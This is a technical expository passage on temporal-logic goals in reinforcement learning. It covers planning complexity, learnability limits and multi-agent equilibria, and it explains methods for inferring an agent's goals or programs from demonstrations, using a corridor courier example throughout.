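| Errands | Symbols in either formula | Memory states, fixed order | Memory states, any order | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 29 | 11 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 |
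| 20 | 59 | 21 | 1,048,576 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

In a building with 100 rooms, the product for ten errands in any order has 102,400 pairs, and for twenty it has about 105 million. Searching the product is still far better than trying every order, because the machine doesn't record the order in which the courier completed errands.

Using a Markovian reward for the same goal does not make planning easier. The reward needs a state that shows which errands remain, so the planner still has 102,400 combinations to consider. Sometimes the environment already includes this information. If each errand is to switch off a lamp, the state of the building shows which lamps are off, and the goal needs no memory of its own. But ten lamps in a building with 100 rooms still produce 102,400 states.

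The size of the machine doesn't always measure how hard the problem is. If the courier can walk between any two rooms and has no deadline, it can do the errands in the order listed. With a deadline, it may need the shortest route. Finding that route is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard, and writing the goal in a different notation doesn't make it easier.

Checking a history takes little computation in either case. A computer can run ten two-state machines instead of one machine with 1,024 states, and check whether all ten have accepted.

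*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a similar saving to produce rewards. Its monitors add registers, which store numbers, to a finite machine. For F a, a register keeps the highest score that a has reached so far. The paper reports that the number of states and transitions grows linearly with the size of the formula. But the monitor's state, as the paper defines it, changes independently of the labels, so the state alone doesn't show which errands remain. The courier has to know the register values to decide where to go next, and ten registers that each hold 0 or 1 have 1,024 possible settings.

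The monitors mainly help a learner by giving it more frequent feedback. Adalat and Belardinelli compared them with monitors that give only true-or-false feedback in 12 simulated environments. Agents trained with the monitors' scores completed more of the task in 11 of the 12. The difference was largest in Acrobot, where an agent swings up a two-part pendulum. Agents completed 95% of that task with the scores and 5% with true-or-false feedback. The environments' own hand-written rewards did better than the scores in nine of the 12.

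### Where the second exponential comes from

The any-order goal needs one exponential. To see how a goal can need two, suppose the courier passes parcels on its round, each marked with a code of n binary digits. At the end, a customer asks for one code, and the goal is that the courier has passed a parcel with that code. Let bᵢ be true when the i-th digit of the code at the current step is 1. The goal is

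F(parcel ∧ F request ∧ (b₁ ↔ F(request ∧ b₁)) ∧ … ∧ (bₙ ↔ F(request ∧ bₙ))),

where ↔ means that both sides have the same truth value. The formula says that, at some parcel, every digit matches the digit in the later request. Each extra digit adds one more bracket, so the formula's length is proportional to n.

Before the request arrives, a deterministic machine has to remember the whole set of codes that the courier has passed. If it forgot whether a code was in the set, the customer could ask for that code. There are 2ⁿ codes, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets:

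| Digits | Codes | Sets of codes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | About 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | About 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

A nondeterministic machine could do this with a little over 1,024 states for ten digits, because it guesses which parcel the customer will ask for and stores only that code. The first exponential arises because the number of possible codes grows exponentially with the number of digits. The second comes from making the machine deterministic, which requires tracking every possible guess at once.

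In a deterministic environment, one exponential is enough, because the planner chooses the whole history and can also choose the right guess. When chance or an adversary picks the request, the planner needs the second step, because the courier has to act before it knows which guess is right. For LTL, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis found a similar gap between checking and planning. Calculating the probability that a given memoryless policy satisfies a formula takes time exponential in the formula's length, while finding the best policy takes doubly exponential time.

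Several kinds of goal avoid the double exponential. A fixed sequence of k errands needs k + 1 memory states, and so does an endless patrol of k places. Goals can also be written about the past, using operators such as "once", which means "now or at some earlier step". The errand becomes "at the office now, and once at the mail". A machine can update the truth of each part from its previous value and the current labels, so it needs only one bit per part. A goal with m parts therefore needs at most 2ᵐ memory states.

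For the parcels, however, this only moves the exponential growth into the formula. The machine still has to distinguish 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets, so a formula about the past needs at least 2ⁿ parts. With ten digits, that is 1,024 parts, roughly one for each code.

Engineers who generate controllers from formulas often use a fragment called GR(1). A GR(1) formula means that if certain things happen infinitely often, certain others do too, such as G F play → G F win for the slot machine. Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar showed in 2006 that a computer can plan for these goals against an adversary in time proportional to the cube of the number of states.

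### Goals that change while the agent is running

So far, the planner has received its goal once, before working out a strategy. In 2026, De Giacomo and colleagues presented a system that lets an agent adopt and drop LTLf goals while it runs. The system always keeps a strategy that achieves all the agent's current goals, whatever the environment does.

Suppose the courier's battery lasts six moves, just enough for the errand. After LLR, the courier is in cell 2 with the mail and has three moves left. Someone now asks it to water a plant in cell 4. A planner that started from scratch with both goals would send the courier back to cell 1 for the mail, and the battery would be too low for that plan. The system instead keeps track of what the courier has already done. Only F office remains of the errand, and the plant is on the way, so the system adopts the new goal.

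If the request is to switch off a light in cell 1, the courier can't do both, because the detour would leave two moves for a walk of four cells. The system then uses priorities:

1. It checks whether the agent can guarantee the new goal together with every goal of higher priority. If not, it rejects the new goal and changes nothing.
2. Otherwise, it adopts the new goal and goes through the lower-priority goals from the most important to the least.
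3. It keeps each of these that the agent can still guarantee together with the goals kept so far, and drops the rest.

If the errand has higher priority than the light, the system refuses the request. If the light has higher priority, it adopts the request and drops the errand. When someone drops a goal, the old strategy still works for the remaining goals, but the system looks for a faster one.

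De Giacomo and colleagues developed two versions that behave identically. One rewrites each formula after every step, as in formula progression. The other turns each formula into an automaton once and then updates the automaton's current memory state.

The version that rewrites formulas has a weaker worst-case guarantee than the version that uses automata. A rewritten formula can become exponentially longer than the original. In the parcel example, it may have to list every code that the courier has passed. Planning takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula, so the proven upper bound for the rewriting version is triply exponential in the length of the original goal. The automata don't grow as the agent moves, so the version that uses them takes at most doubly exponential time. No method can do better in the worst case, because adopting a first goal is already the ordinary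 planning problem.

### Learning in an unknown environment

If the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, it has to learn them by trying actions, and more computation can't replace those trials. Yang and colleagues prove that for most LTL goals, no fixed number of trials is always enough.

The standard is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. Given a tolerance ε and a failure rate δ, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose probability of satisfying the goal is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

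The proof uses two environments that are nearly impossible to tell apart. In the courier example, a lobby has two doors. One leads to the office and the other to a cellar with no way out, but the courier doesn't know which is which. Both doors usually stick, opening with probability p on each try. The goal is F office. A courier that always tries the office door succeeds with probability 1, and one that always tries the cellar door never succeeds.

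Call the two possibilities building A and building B. The argument has four steps:

1. If neither door opens during the N practice tries, the courier's observations are equally likely in both buildings, so they give it no reason to prefer one door.
2. Any policy's satisfaction probabilities in A and B add up to 1. Some door eventually opens, and that door leads to the office in exactly one of the buildings. For any ε below ½, no policy is therefore within ε of the best in both.
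3. So if the courier has seen no door open, its chance of returning a bad policy is at least ½ in one of the buildings.
4. The chance of seeing no door open is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. For the overall failure rate to be at most δ, ½(1 − p)ᴺ can't exceed δ, which gives N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

The table shows the result for δ = 0.1:

| p | Highest chance of seeing a door open in 1,000 tries | Tries needed |
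|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.63 | 1,609 |
| 0.0001 | 0.10 | 16,094 |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 160,943 |

As p approaches 0, the number of tries the learner needs grows without limit, although the number of states and actions stays the same. Whatever N the learner chooses in advance, there is some building where N tries are too few. This holds even if the learner can test any action in any state without walking there.

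Yang and colleagues extend the proof to every formula that isn't finitary, meaning every formula that no fixed number of steps always settles. They show that each such formula has a history in which later steps can always reverse whether the formula is satisfied. For the goal G F mail, a courier that stays at the mail satisfies the formula, but at any step it could leave for good and violate it. They then label a pair of environments like the two buildings so that one exit satisfies the formula and the other violates it. Only finitary formulas are PAC-learnable.

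Yang and colleagues also tested several existing learning algorithms. In one experiment, they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 and measured how many samples an algorithm needed to have a 90% chance of finding a nearly optimal policy. The number rose steeply, as the theorem predicts.

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved the impossibility for safety goals such as G ¬office. They trace it to a lack of robustness, meaning that a tiny error in the model can turn the best policy into the worst. In an example adapted from theirs, an agent must never fall. It can wait on a ledge, where it falls with probability δ at each step, or go through a door that leads to permanent safety with probability δ and to a fall otherwise.

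If δ is exactly 0, waiting succeeds with probability 1 and the door with probability 0. If δ is one in a million, an agent that waits forever will eventually fall, so the door is better. No finite number of observations can establish that δ is exactly 0. Discounted rewards don't have this problem, because a small enough error in the probabilities changes a policy's value only slightly.

### Ways around the impossibility

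The theorem doesn't rule out learning in every building, and each way around it gives up some part of the requirement.

Suppose the courier has a deadline of 1,000 tries to reach the office. If p is 0.00001, even the right door opens in time in only 1% of runs, so choosing the wrong one lowers the chance of success by at most 0.01. If p is large enough for the choice to matter, the courier will probably see a door open while it learns. Deadlines make LTL formulas long, but specialised languages can state such goals briefly.

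If the courier knows that p is at least 0.001, then 1,609 tries are enough for δ = 0.1 in the lobby. Yang and colleagues cite one algorithm that gives a guarantee when the user supplies the smallest transition probability, and another that requires the time the environment takes to settle into a steady pattern. In a real building, someone would have to justify these numbers.

In a best-effort approach, the learner can stop after a fixed time and report a bound, ε, on how far its policy is from optimal. In the worst case ε is 1, a bound that every policy meets.

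With a discount factor γ and a reward of 1 for entering the office, trying the right door is worth p/(1 − γ(1 − p)). For p = 0.00001 and γ = 0.99, this is about 0.001, so a mistake is again almost harmless. The drawback is that discounting changes the goal.

Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward machine has the right optimal policy for F office in every environment. Suppose a quick route reaches the office in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a dead end, while a slow route has a 0.001 chance of reaching it at each step. The slow route is better under the formula because it eventually succeeds with probability 1. With γ = 0.99, however, the quick route has a discounted value of 0.9 and the slow one 0.09. Raising γ above about 0.99989 gives the slow route the higher value, but an even slower route would need an even higher γ. The theorem also covers discounted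 rewards that depend on the whole history, so more memory wouldn't help.

Several methods therefore use discount factors very close to 1. In one described by Alur and colleagues, the agent receives a small reward in each accepting state, and the discount factor is closer to 1 in all other states. If the discount factors are close enough to 1, the policy that earns the most reward is also the most likely to satisfy the specification. But how close they need to be depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) objects that users therefore have no clear way to choose them. He adds that methods with such guarantees can need too many samples to be practical, and develops one that needs fewer.

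### From formulas to average rewards

Another option is to replace the discounted sum with the long-run average reward per step. A machine can give a reward of 1 on every step after the courier first reaches the office. The average is then 1 for any run that reaches the office, however long it takes, and 0 for any other run. The expected average therefore equals the probability of satisfying F office. Alur and colleagues give this construction and a similar one for safety goals.

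They also prove that no single machine of this kind works for G F mail in every environment. For example, one route might bring the courier to the mail once every million steps forever, while another keeps it at the mail permanently with probability 0.99 and otherwise never gets it there. The first route is better under the formula because it satisfies it with probability 1, compared with 0.99 for the second. But if a machine gives a reward of 1 for each step at the mail, the first route's expected average reward per step is only 0.000001, compared with 0.99 for the second.

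The machine could keep giving rewards for 1,000 steps after each visit, but this only raises the first route's average to 0.001. A machine with finitely many memory states can't distinguish a very long gap between visits from a final departure, so every such machine fails for some gap length.

Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine designed for the states and actions of a particular environment could succeed. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) proves that finite-memory reward machines can turn any LTL goal into an average-reward problem whose optimal policies are also optimal for the goal. The result covers all ω-regular goals, a wider class that includes everything a Büchi automaton can recognise. The paper also shows that a learner can find an optimal policy in the limit by approximately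 solving a sequence of discounted problems.

This is compatible with the impossibility proof, because learning in the limit doesn't guarantee success within a fixed number of samples. A courier that keeps trying both doors, and starts again whenever it ends up in the cellar, will eventually see a door open and know which one to use, but nobody can say in advance how many tries that will take.

### Several agents with their own goals

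When several agents share an environment, the best plan for one depends on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Rational verification is the study of which equilibria exist in such a system and what happens in them.

An equilibrium in deterministic strategies may not exist. Suppose two couriers simultaneously choose the left or right door at every step. The first wants them to choose the same door eventually, F same, and the second wants this never to happen, G ¬same. If their choices never match, the first courier can switch to a strategy that produces a match, because the second's choices are predictable. If their choices match at some point, the second can switch to choosing the opposite door from the first at every step. One of them therefore always has a reason to change strategy.

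To find an equilibrium, a computer can first work out what each agent could guarantee if all the others joined forces against it. It then searches for a history in which every agent does at least that well. No agent gains by deviating from this history, because the others would then hold it to what it could have guaranteed.

Rational verification with LTL goals involves planning against an adversary, which takes doubly exponential time in the size of the formulas. Julian Gutierrez, Michael Wooldridge and colleagues have shown that its main problems are 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL, even when the environment's states are listed one by one. Michael Ummels and Dominik Wojtczak proved in 2011 that if each agent instead maximises an average payoff, deciding whether a suitable equilibrium exists is NP-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for solving this problem, but a computer can check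 a proposed solution in polynomial time.

The gap partly reflects how the two problems describe goals. Average payoffs are numbers attached to listed states, so any memory that the goal needs is already in the environment. If a courier earns a payoff each time it finishes a round of ten errands, the environment must list 1,024 states for every room, one for each set of completed errands. Conversely, if the designer supplies temporal goals as deterministic machines, the doubly exponential translation is no longer needed. Restricting the goals to GR(1) formulas also lowers the complexity, in many cases to polynomial space.

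The game does have an equilibrium if the couriers can use random strategies. If the first courier flips a coin at every step, it will eventually match the second with probability 1, whatever the second does, so the second has nothing to gain by changing its strategy. But Ummels and Wojtczak proved that, for average payoffs, no algorithm can always decide whether an equilibrium in random strategies exists.

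Planning for two players with exactly opposed preferences can avoid the search for an equilibrium. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that if each drone in their delivery game minimises the worst rank it might end up with, the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. A computer can therefore plan for each drone separately. This holds if both players judge strategies by their worst outcomes, even when they leave some outcomes unranked.

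## The cost of inferring such a goal from an agent's behaviour

A planner starts from a goal and works out what to do. An observer who watches a courier walk LLRR has to do the reverse and infer the goal from the actions. In inverse planning, the observer looks for a goal that would make the observed actions sensible. The observer lists candidate goals, works out how an agent with each goal would behave, and compares the results with what the agent did.

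### Bayes' rule in the corridor

Bayes' rule turns the comparison into probabilities. For a goal g and an observed history h,

P(g | h) = P(h | g) × P(g) / Z,

where Z is the sum of P(h | g′) × P(g′) over all candidate goals g′. The prior P(g) is how plausible the goal was before the observer saw anything. The likelihood P(h | g) is the chance that an agent with goal g would produce the history h, and the posterior P(g | h) is how plausible the goal is afterwards. If actions have random outcomes, the chance of each outcome is the same whatever the agent wants, so it cancels out and only the agent's choices matter.

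Suppose the courier's goal is "mail", "mail then office" or "both in any order", all equally plausible at first. Assume the courier picks at random, with equal probability, from the shortest plans that achieve its goal, and moves at random once it has finished.

| Goal | Chance of LL | Posterior after LL | Chance of LLRR | Posterior after LLRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
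| Mail then office | 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Both in any order | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.29 |

A courier with the goal "both in any order" has two shortest plans, LLRRRR and RRLLLL, so it starts with LL only half the time. A courier that only wants the mail has finished after LL, and if it then moves at random, its next two moves will be RR a quarter of the time.

By the end of LLRRRR, the posteriors are 0.04, 0.64 and 0.32. The ratio between the last two stays at two to one however long the observer watches this walk. Starting the courier in cell 4 would distinguish those two goals in one move. The office is in the next cell to the right, so a courier that accepts either order would step right, and one that needs the mail first would step left.

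A single mistake by the agent can break an inference that assumes perfect planning. If the courier steps right by mistake and then turns back, all three goals have a likelihood of 0, and Bayes' rule gives 0/0. Most methods therefore assume noisy choice. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the value of taking that action and acting well afterwards. The agent chooses at random when β = 0 and approaches perfect planning as β grows.

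Under the courier's reward machine, going left from cell 3 without mail is worth 0.59 and going right is worth 0.48. The courier goes left with probability 0.53 if β is 1, 0.75 if β is 10, and 0.996 if β is 50. A wrong step now counts as evidence against the errand without ruling it out. But someone has to choose or estimate β. If it is too high, the observer takes every slip as a sign of some other goal, and if it is too low, the observed actions hardly change the posteriors.

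### Goals that fit too well

A fourth candidate, "make exactly these moves", gives LLRR a likelihood of 1, as "mail then office" does. With four equal priors, both have a posterior probability of 0.36. They stay equal however often the agent repeats the same walk, so only a lower prior can make the list of moves less probable than "mail then office".

The usual choice is a prior based on description length, which halves a goal's probability for each extra bit needed to write it down. This works only with enough data. In an alphabet of ten symbols, the five-symbol errand formula is one of 100,000 strings of that length, while LLRRRR is one of 64 lists of six moves. After a single walk, this prior favours the list by about 1,600 to 1. Suppose the observer also sees the courier walk LRRRR from cell 2 and LLLRRRR from cell 4. The three lists together have 18 moves and are one of 262,144 possibilities,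 so the prior now favours the formula by 2.6 to 1. Each further walk lengthens the list but not the formula.

Goals can also be too easy to satisfy. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) point out in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* that a reward of zero everywhere makes every demonstration optimal. The likelihood does help here, because under the Boltzmann model an agent with this reward has only a 1/64 chance of walking LLRRRR.

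Inferring the goal is harder when two goals lead to the same behaviour in one environment but not in another. The errand formula permits a visit to the office before the mail, and adding ¬office U mail forbids one. In the corridor, this makes no difference to a courier that starts in cells 1 to 4 and takes the shortest route, because that route never reaches the office first. It would matter in a building where the way to the mail room leads through the office. An observer who has only seen the corridor can't know which goal the courier has, and an observer who prefers simpler goals will choose the one without the extra rule even if the courier follows that rule.

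### Candidates, plans and search

Inferring such a goal takes a lot of computation for three reasons. First, there are many candidates. An alphabet of ten symbols gives about 11 billion expressions of up to ten symbols. Many are ungrammatical or equivalent to others, but the number of distinct formulas still grows exponentially with length. Second, the observer must solve a separate planning problem for each candidate, which can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Third, nobody can plan for billions of candidates, so the observer needs a way to search for the good ones.

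Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, has an easier search. In its classic form, the user chooses a fixed list of features, such as "in cell 5", and the reward is a weighted sum of them. A widely used version adjusts each weight by the difference between how often the demonstrator encountered the feature and how often an agent with the current reward would. If the courier is in cell 5 more often than the current reward predicts, the weight for cell 5 goes up. Each adjustment requires solving one planning problem, but comparing the solution with the demonstrator's behaviour gives the direction in which to change every weight at once.

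A search over formulas has no gradient to follow. Replacing ∧ with ∨ in F(mail ∧ F office) changes the goal from "collect the mail, then go to the office" to "collect the mail or go to the office", and there is no intermediate formula whose fit to the observed behaviour could show whether the change is an improvement.

Fitting weights is easy because someone has already chosen the reward's structure, including which parts of the history it can depend on. If the features cover only the five cells and the moves, a method that matches discounted feature counts can't tell the courier from its memoryless imitator. A programmer who knows the goal can add the missing bit of memory, but Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia note that an observer can't, because the observer is still trying to learn what matters.

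### Inferring formulas

Researchers have tried different ways to reduce this computation since 2017. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, kept the planning and searched the formulas by trial and error. Their measure of fit, the violation cost, is the smallest discounted number of steps we have to skip so that the remaining steps satisfy the formula. On LLRRRR, the errand formula has a violation cost of 0. For G ¬office, we have to skip the arrival in cell 5 at step 6, so the violation cost is 0.9⁶ = 0.53. They subtract the expected violation cost of random behaviour so that a formula that is always true gets no credit.

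Their search used genetic programming, which mutates and recombines formulas over many generations. It ran 20 times, with 100 formulas in each of 50 generations, and considered only formulas that begin with G. From each run they kept the formulas that no other formula beat on both fit and length.

One of Kasenberg and Scheutz's test worlds had two states, good and bad. The action "try" had a 1% chance of leading to the good state, and the other action never led there. The demonstrator's goal was G good, and it kept trying but nearly always failed. When formulas were scored by what had happened, G good was returned in only 2 of the 20 runs, because an observer who looks only at outcomes can't recognise a failed attempt. The other 18 runs returned a formula that is never true. When formulas were scored by the demonstrator's actions, G good was returned in all 20 runs.

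The other world had 77 states and a vacuum robot with a small battery. The demonstrator's goal was G((X vacuum) U roomClean), roughly "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". None of the 20 runs returned this goal. They all returned G roomClean and G F roomClean, which are shorter, and G F roomClean also fitted better. Kasenberg and Scheutz say that G roomClean arguably describes the behaviour better than the real goal, because it is simpler and produces the same actions. That is reasonable for prediction, but it means the demonstrations couldn't reveal the actual goal.

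The search in this small world took 9 hours and 9 minutes on average when it scored formulas by actions. Kasenberg and Scheutz call the method intractable for much larger problems. They concede that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would probably have handled both worlds faster, because a reward on single states is enough for each.

In 2018, Ankit Shah and colleagues introduced a method that needs less computation because it scores formulas without a planner. They extended it in a journal version, *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021). They allow only formulas built from three kinds of clause: something always holds, a subtask eventually happens, or one subtask comes before another. If a demonstration satisfies a formula with N clauses, they make its likelihood under that formula proportional to 2ᴺ, reasoning that a demanding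 formula is unlikely to be satisfied by luck. "Mail" has one clause, "both in any order" has two, and "mail then office" has three, so one walk of LLRRRR gives them weights of 2, 4 and 8. When Shah and colleagues instead gave all satisfied formulas the same likelihood, the method tended to infer simple formulas that specified little about the task.

Randomly sampling 10,000 formulas took about 10 minutes for 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes for 50. An earlier method, which tries all short formulas before longer ones, took 33 minutes to find formulas with three clauses, and none of those formulas captured the task. With five clauses allowed, it hadn't finished after 24 hours.

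Six people set a dinner table while avoiding a centrepiece, producing 71 demonstrations. The true formula required the large plate to go down before the small one, and the small one before the bowl. With one prior over orderings, this formula was always among the five most probable. But the most probable formula from all 71 demonstrations, apparently under another prior, also required the fork before the spoon. Nobody had asked for this order, but the participants had followed it in all but four demonstrations, so their habit was inferred as a requirement.

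Leaving out the planner also means that the score doesn't account for what the agent could have done instead. Suppose "cell 2" were one of the candidate subtasks. The courier can't get from cell 3 to cell 1 without passing through cell 2, yet the clause "cell 2 before cell 1" would double the likelihood with every walk.

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) avoids this mistake without planning for each candidate formula. It scores a formula only by comparing how often the demonstrator satisfies it with how often an agent acting at random would. A random courier that reaches cell 1 has always been in cell 2 first, so adding that clause doesn't change its success rate or raise the formula's score.

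For the original three goals, we can count the 64 possible walks. "Mail" is true of 29, "both in any order" of 2 and "mail then office" of 1. If the demonstrator always succeeds, the likelihood of LLRRRR is 1 divided by this count. With equal priors, the three ways of scoring give these posteriors after LLRRRR:

| Scoring | Work for each candidate | Mail | Mail then office | Both in any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
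| Shortest plans | Solve a planning problem | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Number of clauses | Check the demonstrations | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Comparison with random moves | Also find the random success rate | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

Calculating the random success rate is a hard counting problem in general, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues try to avoid it where they can. If one formula implies another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter formula always scores at least as well. The errand implies "mail", so we can drop "mail" without calculating its rate.

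A weakness of this shortcut is that it would select the list of demonstrations itself, the strictest description of the data, if that list were a candidate. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues treat candidates as equally likely in advance, so only the limited set of candidates excludes such lists.

In one experiment, a robot in a grid of coloured tiles already had the goal of reaching a yellow charging tile without touching lava. Five demonstrations were meant to teach it to visit a drying tile before charging if it had stepped in water. The method picked exactly this rule from 930 candidates. It took about 95 seconds and calculated the random success rate for 172 of them.

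They also fitted an ordinary reward to the simpler task of charging while avoiding lava. The agent that maximised this reward behaved well in the original grid. When they removed one charging tile, the path with the highest reward ran through the lava, whereas a formula that forbids lava still rules out that path.

The 2017 score treats lucky outcomes as if the agent could plan on them, so it suits only environments without chance or agents that fix all their moves in advance. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia removed this restriction in 2019. In their model, the agent chooses by a Boltzmann-type rule and can correct its course, for example after a gust of wind. Even a failed demonstration can then reveal a goal. In one of their examples, the agent never reaches the yellow tile, but its attempted moves make it fairly clear that it was trying to.

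Their calculation takes exponential time if applied naively, because it considers every possible history. They make it polynomial by merging branches whose differences no longer affect the result. For a courier with 20 moves, the tree of histories has over a million endpoints. Merging branches with the same cell, memory state and time leaves at most 15 × 21 = 315 points.

### Inferring machines

All these methods choose from a list or grammar of formulas. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) instead searches for a finite automaton without knowing in advance how much memory it needs, and uses the planner to find what is wrong with the current guess.

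Suppose the current guess for the courier's goal is F office. A courier with this goal would walk RR, so the demonstration's first two moves to the left are surprising. The method searches for a history whose relabelling would make the demonstration less surprising, and finds RR. It labels RR a failure and passes it to a separate routine that finds small machines consistent with labelled examples. The new machine might require a visit to the mail. The method then repeats the cycle, and can drop labels that turn out to be unhelpful.

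In their example, the wind blows an agent into water, and the agent then detours to a drying tile before heading for the charger. The goal "avoid lava and reach the charger" doesn't explain the detour, but a machine with one more rule does. They report that the method, which uses a prior that favours small machines, finds such machines from one or two demonstrations. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (2024) extends this work to machines whose transitions have probabilities.

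A reward machine has both a structure and numerical rewards, which can be inferred in two stages. In *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022) first use a discrete search to find the memory states and transitions, then fit the rewards with the usual gradient method on pairs of observation and memory state.

That search looks for a machine whose memory makes the next event label easier to predict. For each step, it counts how many different labels have followed the same combination of memory state and current label, then adds up the logarithms of these counts. On LLRRRR without any memory, a step with no label can lead to "mail", "office" or no label again. There are five such steps, so the score is 5 × ln 3 = 5.5. If the machine remembers whether the courier has the mail, only two of these three outcomes are possible in each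 memory state, and the score falls to 5 × ln 2 = 3.5. Because the score measures how predictable the labels are, it would also favour a machine that remembers a pattern in the environment unrelated to the goal.

Saqur and colleagues tested this in the office grid from the 2018 work on reward machines, giving all methods optimal demonstrations. When the agent only had to reach one location, their method and two standard ones all succeeded. In the four tasks that depended on order, such as fetching coffee for the office or visiting four places in turn, only their method succeeded. The standard methods failed, as theory predicts, because they had no memory. The result shows that memory can be learned from demonstrations in a small grid, but not how the method compares with a standard one whose user supplies the right memory.

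### Inferring programs with a language model

Programs are the hardest of the three notations to search, since an unrestricted language contains every computable rule. ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables), which Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, leaves most of this search to a large language model. The method has four steps:

1. The language model reads the agent's observations and actions so far and writes candidate Python programs that could have produced them, 30 in the main experiments.
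2. Each program gets a prior equal to the probability that the language model assigned to its text.
3. Each program predicts one action per step. That action gets probability 1 − ε, and the others share ε. Multiplying these probabilities over the history gives the program's likelihood.
4. The programs vote on the next action, weighted by their posteriors.

ROTE uses sequential Monte Carlo, which maintains a weighted set of guesses and replaces poor ones. The guesses are programs, and ROTE replaces those that predict almost nothing correctly with new ones from the language model.

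For the courier, let ε be 0.1. "Go to the mail, then to the office" and "go left to the wall, then right to the wall" both predict all six moves of LLRRRR, so each has a likelihood of 0.9⁶ = 0.53. "Always go right" mispredicts two moves and has a likelihood of 0.007. The observer calculates these likelihoods by running each program, without solving a separate planning problem. A program can still call a planner, for example to find the shortest path to a block.

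Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in two simulated worlds. Construction is a grid with walls and coloured blocks, where the agents followed ten hand-written scripts, such as patrolling the walls or bringing a green block to a corner. In Partnr, a household simulator, a language model controlled a robot that did chores, and the task was to predict which tool it would use next. The methods compared with ROTE included asking a language model directly for the next action, and AutoToM, a program that does inverse planning over goals and beliefs proposed by a language model. The table gives each method's best accuracy across three language models and, for ROTE, several settings. The last column gives the accuracy of guessing uniformly at random.

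| Test | ROTE | Asking directly | AutoToM | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, several steps ahead | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| People, several steps ahead | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Household robot, next tool | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

ROTE also did significantly better than a neural network trained to imitate the agents. But for people's behaviour, the two other methods in the table did no better than guessing, so the comparison there shows little more than that ROTE works to some extent. AutoToM scored exactly 0 with two of the three language models, which looks more like a failure to run properly than evidence against inverse planning. The language models had only 8 or 16 billion parameters, and stronger ones might change the results for every method.

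Ten people acted out the ten scripts in their own way, without seeing the code. Another 25 people each saw 20 steps of this behaviour and predicted the next five actions. Jha and colleagues report that ROTE predicted people's actions about as well as these human observers did. In a further study with the scripted agents, the difference between ROTE and people was again not significant (p = 0.31 for the next action and 0.17 for several), though this doesn't prove that they predict equally well. The human observers also had an advantage, since they first saw three other examples of the same agent.

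The differences between tasks matter more here than the averages. ROTE was better than people at predicting repetitive behaviour, such as moving up and down or tracing an L. People were much better at predicting a clockwise patrol and behaviour in tasks with a clear goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

ROTE is slower than the imitating network or asking a language model directly when the observer wants a single prediction, because it has to write and check programs first. It is far faster for a long series of predictions, since each further prediction only requires running an existing program, while the other methods based on language models have to generate new text at every step. Jha and colleagues report that, on one graphics processor, ROTE's running time grows orders of magnitude more slowly than that of the other methods.

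### Predicting behaviour without knowing the goal

An obvious objection is that ROTE saves effort because it only has to predict what an agent will do, which is easier than representing what the agent is trying to bring about. Jha and colleagues agree that their work concerns only the prediction of actions. They suggest that if a belief is a disposition to act, as some philosophers have held, inferring how an agent makes its decisions amounts to inferring its beliefs. But a disposition covers situations that haven't arisen, and 20 observed steps don't show what the agent would do in most of them.

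If someone swaps the mail and the office, for instance, the errand program and the wall-to-wall program predict opposite first moves. Both fitted the earlier walks equally well, so the observer's prediction depends on which program the language model was more likely to write.

The loss is greater if the observer wants to help. An assistant that knows the errand can work out that bringing the mail to cell 3 would save the courier four moves, but one that knows only the wall-to-wall program can't tell whether moving the mail would help, hinder or make no difference.

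Jha and colleagues tested whether programs carry over to new surroundings. They inferred programs from 20 steps in one grid, then placed the same agent in a different grid and predicted its next ten actions without updating anything. ROTE's accuracy fell but stayed well above that of the other methods, so the programs were more than lists of moves. However, a script like "patrol counterclockwise" refers to walls, and the new grid had walls too. The test is weaker evidence about an agent whose route changes completely because the thing it wants has moved.

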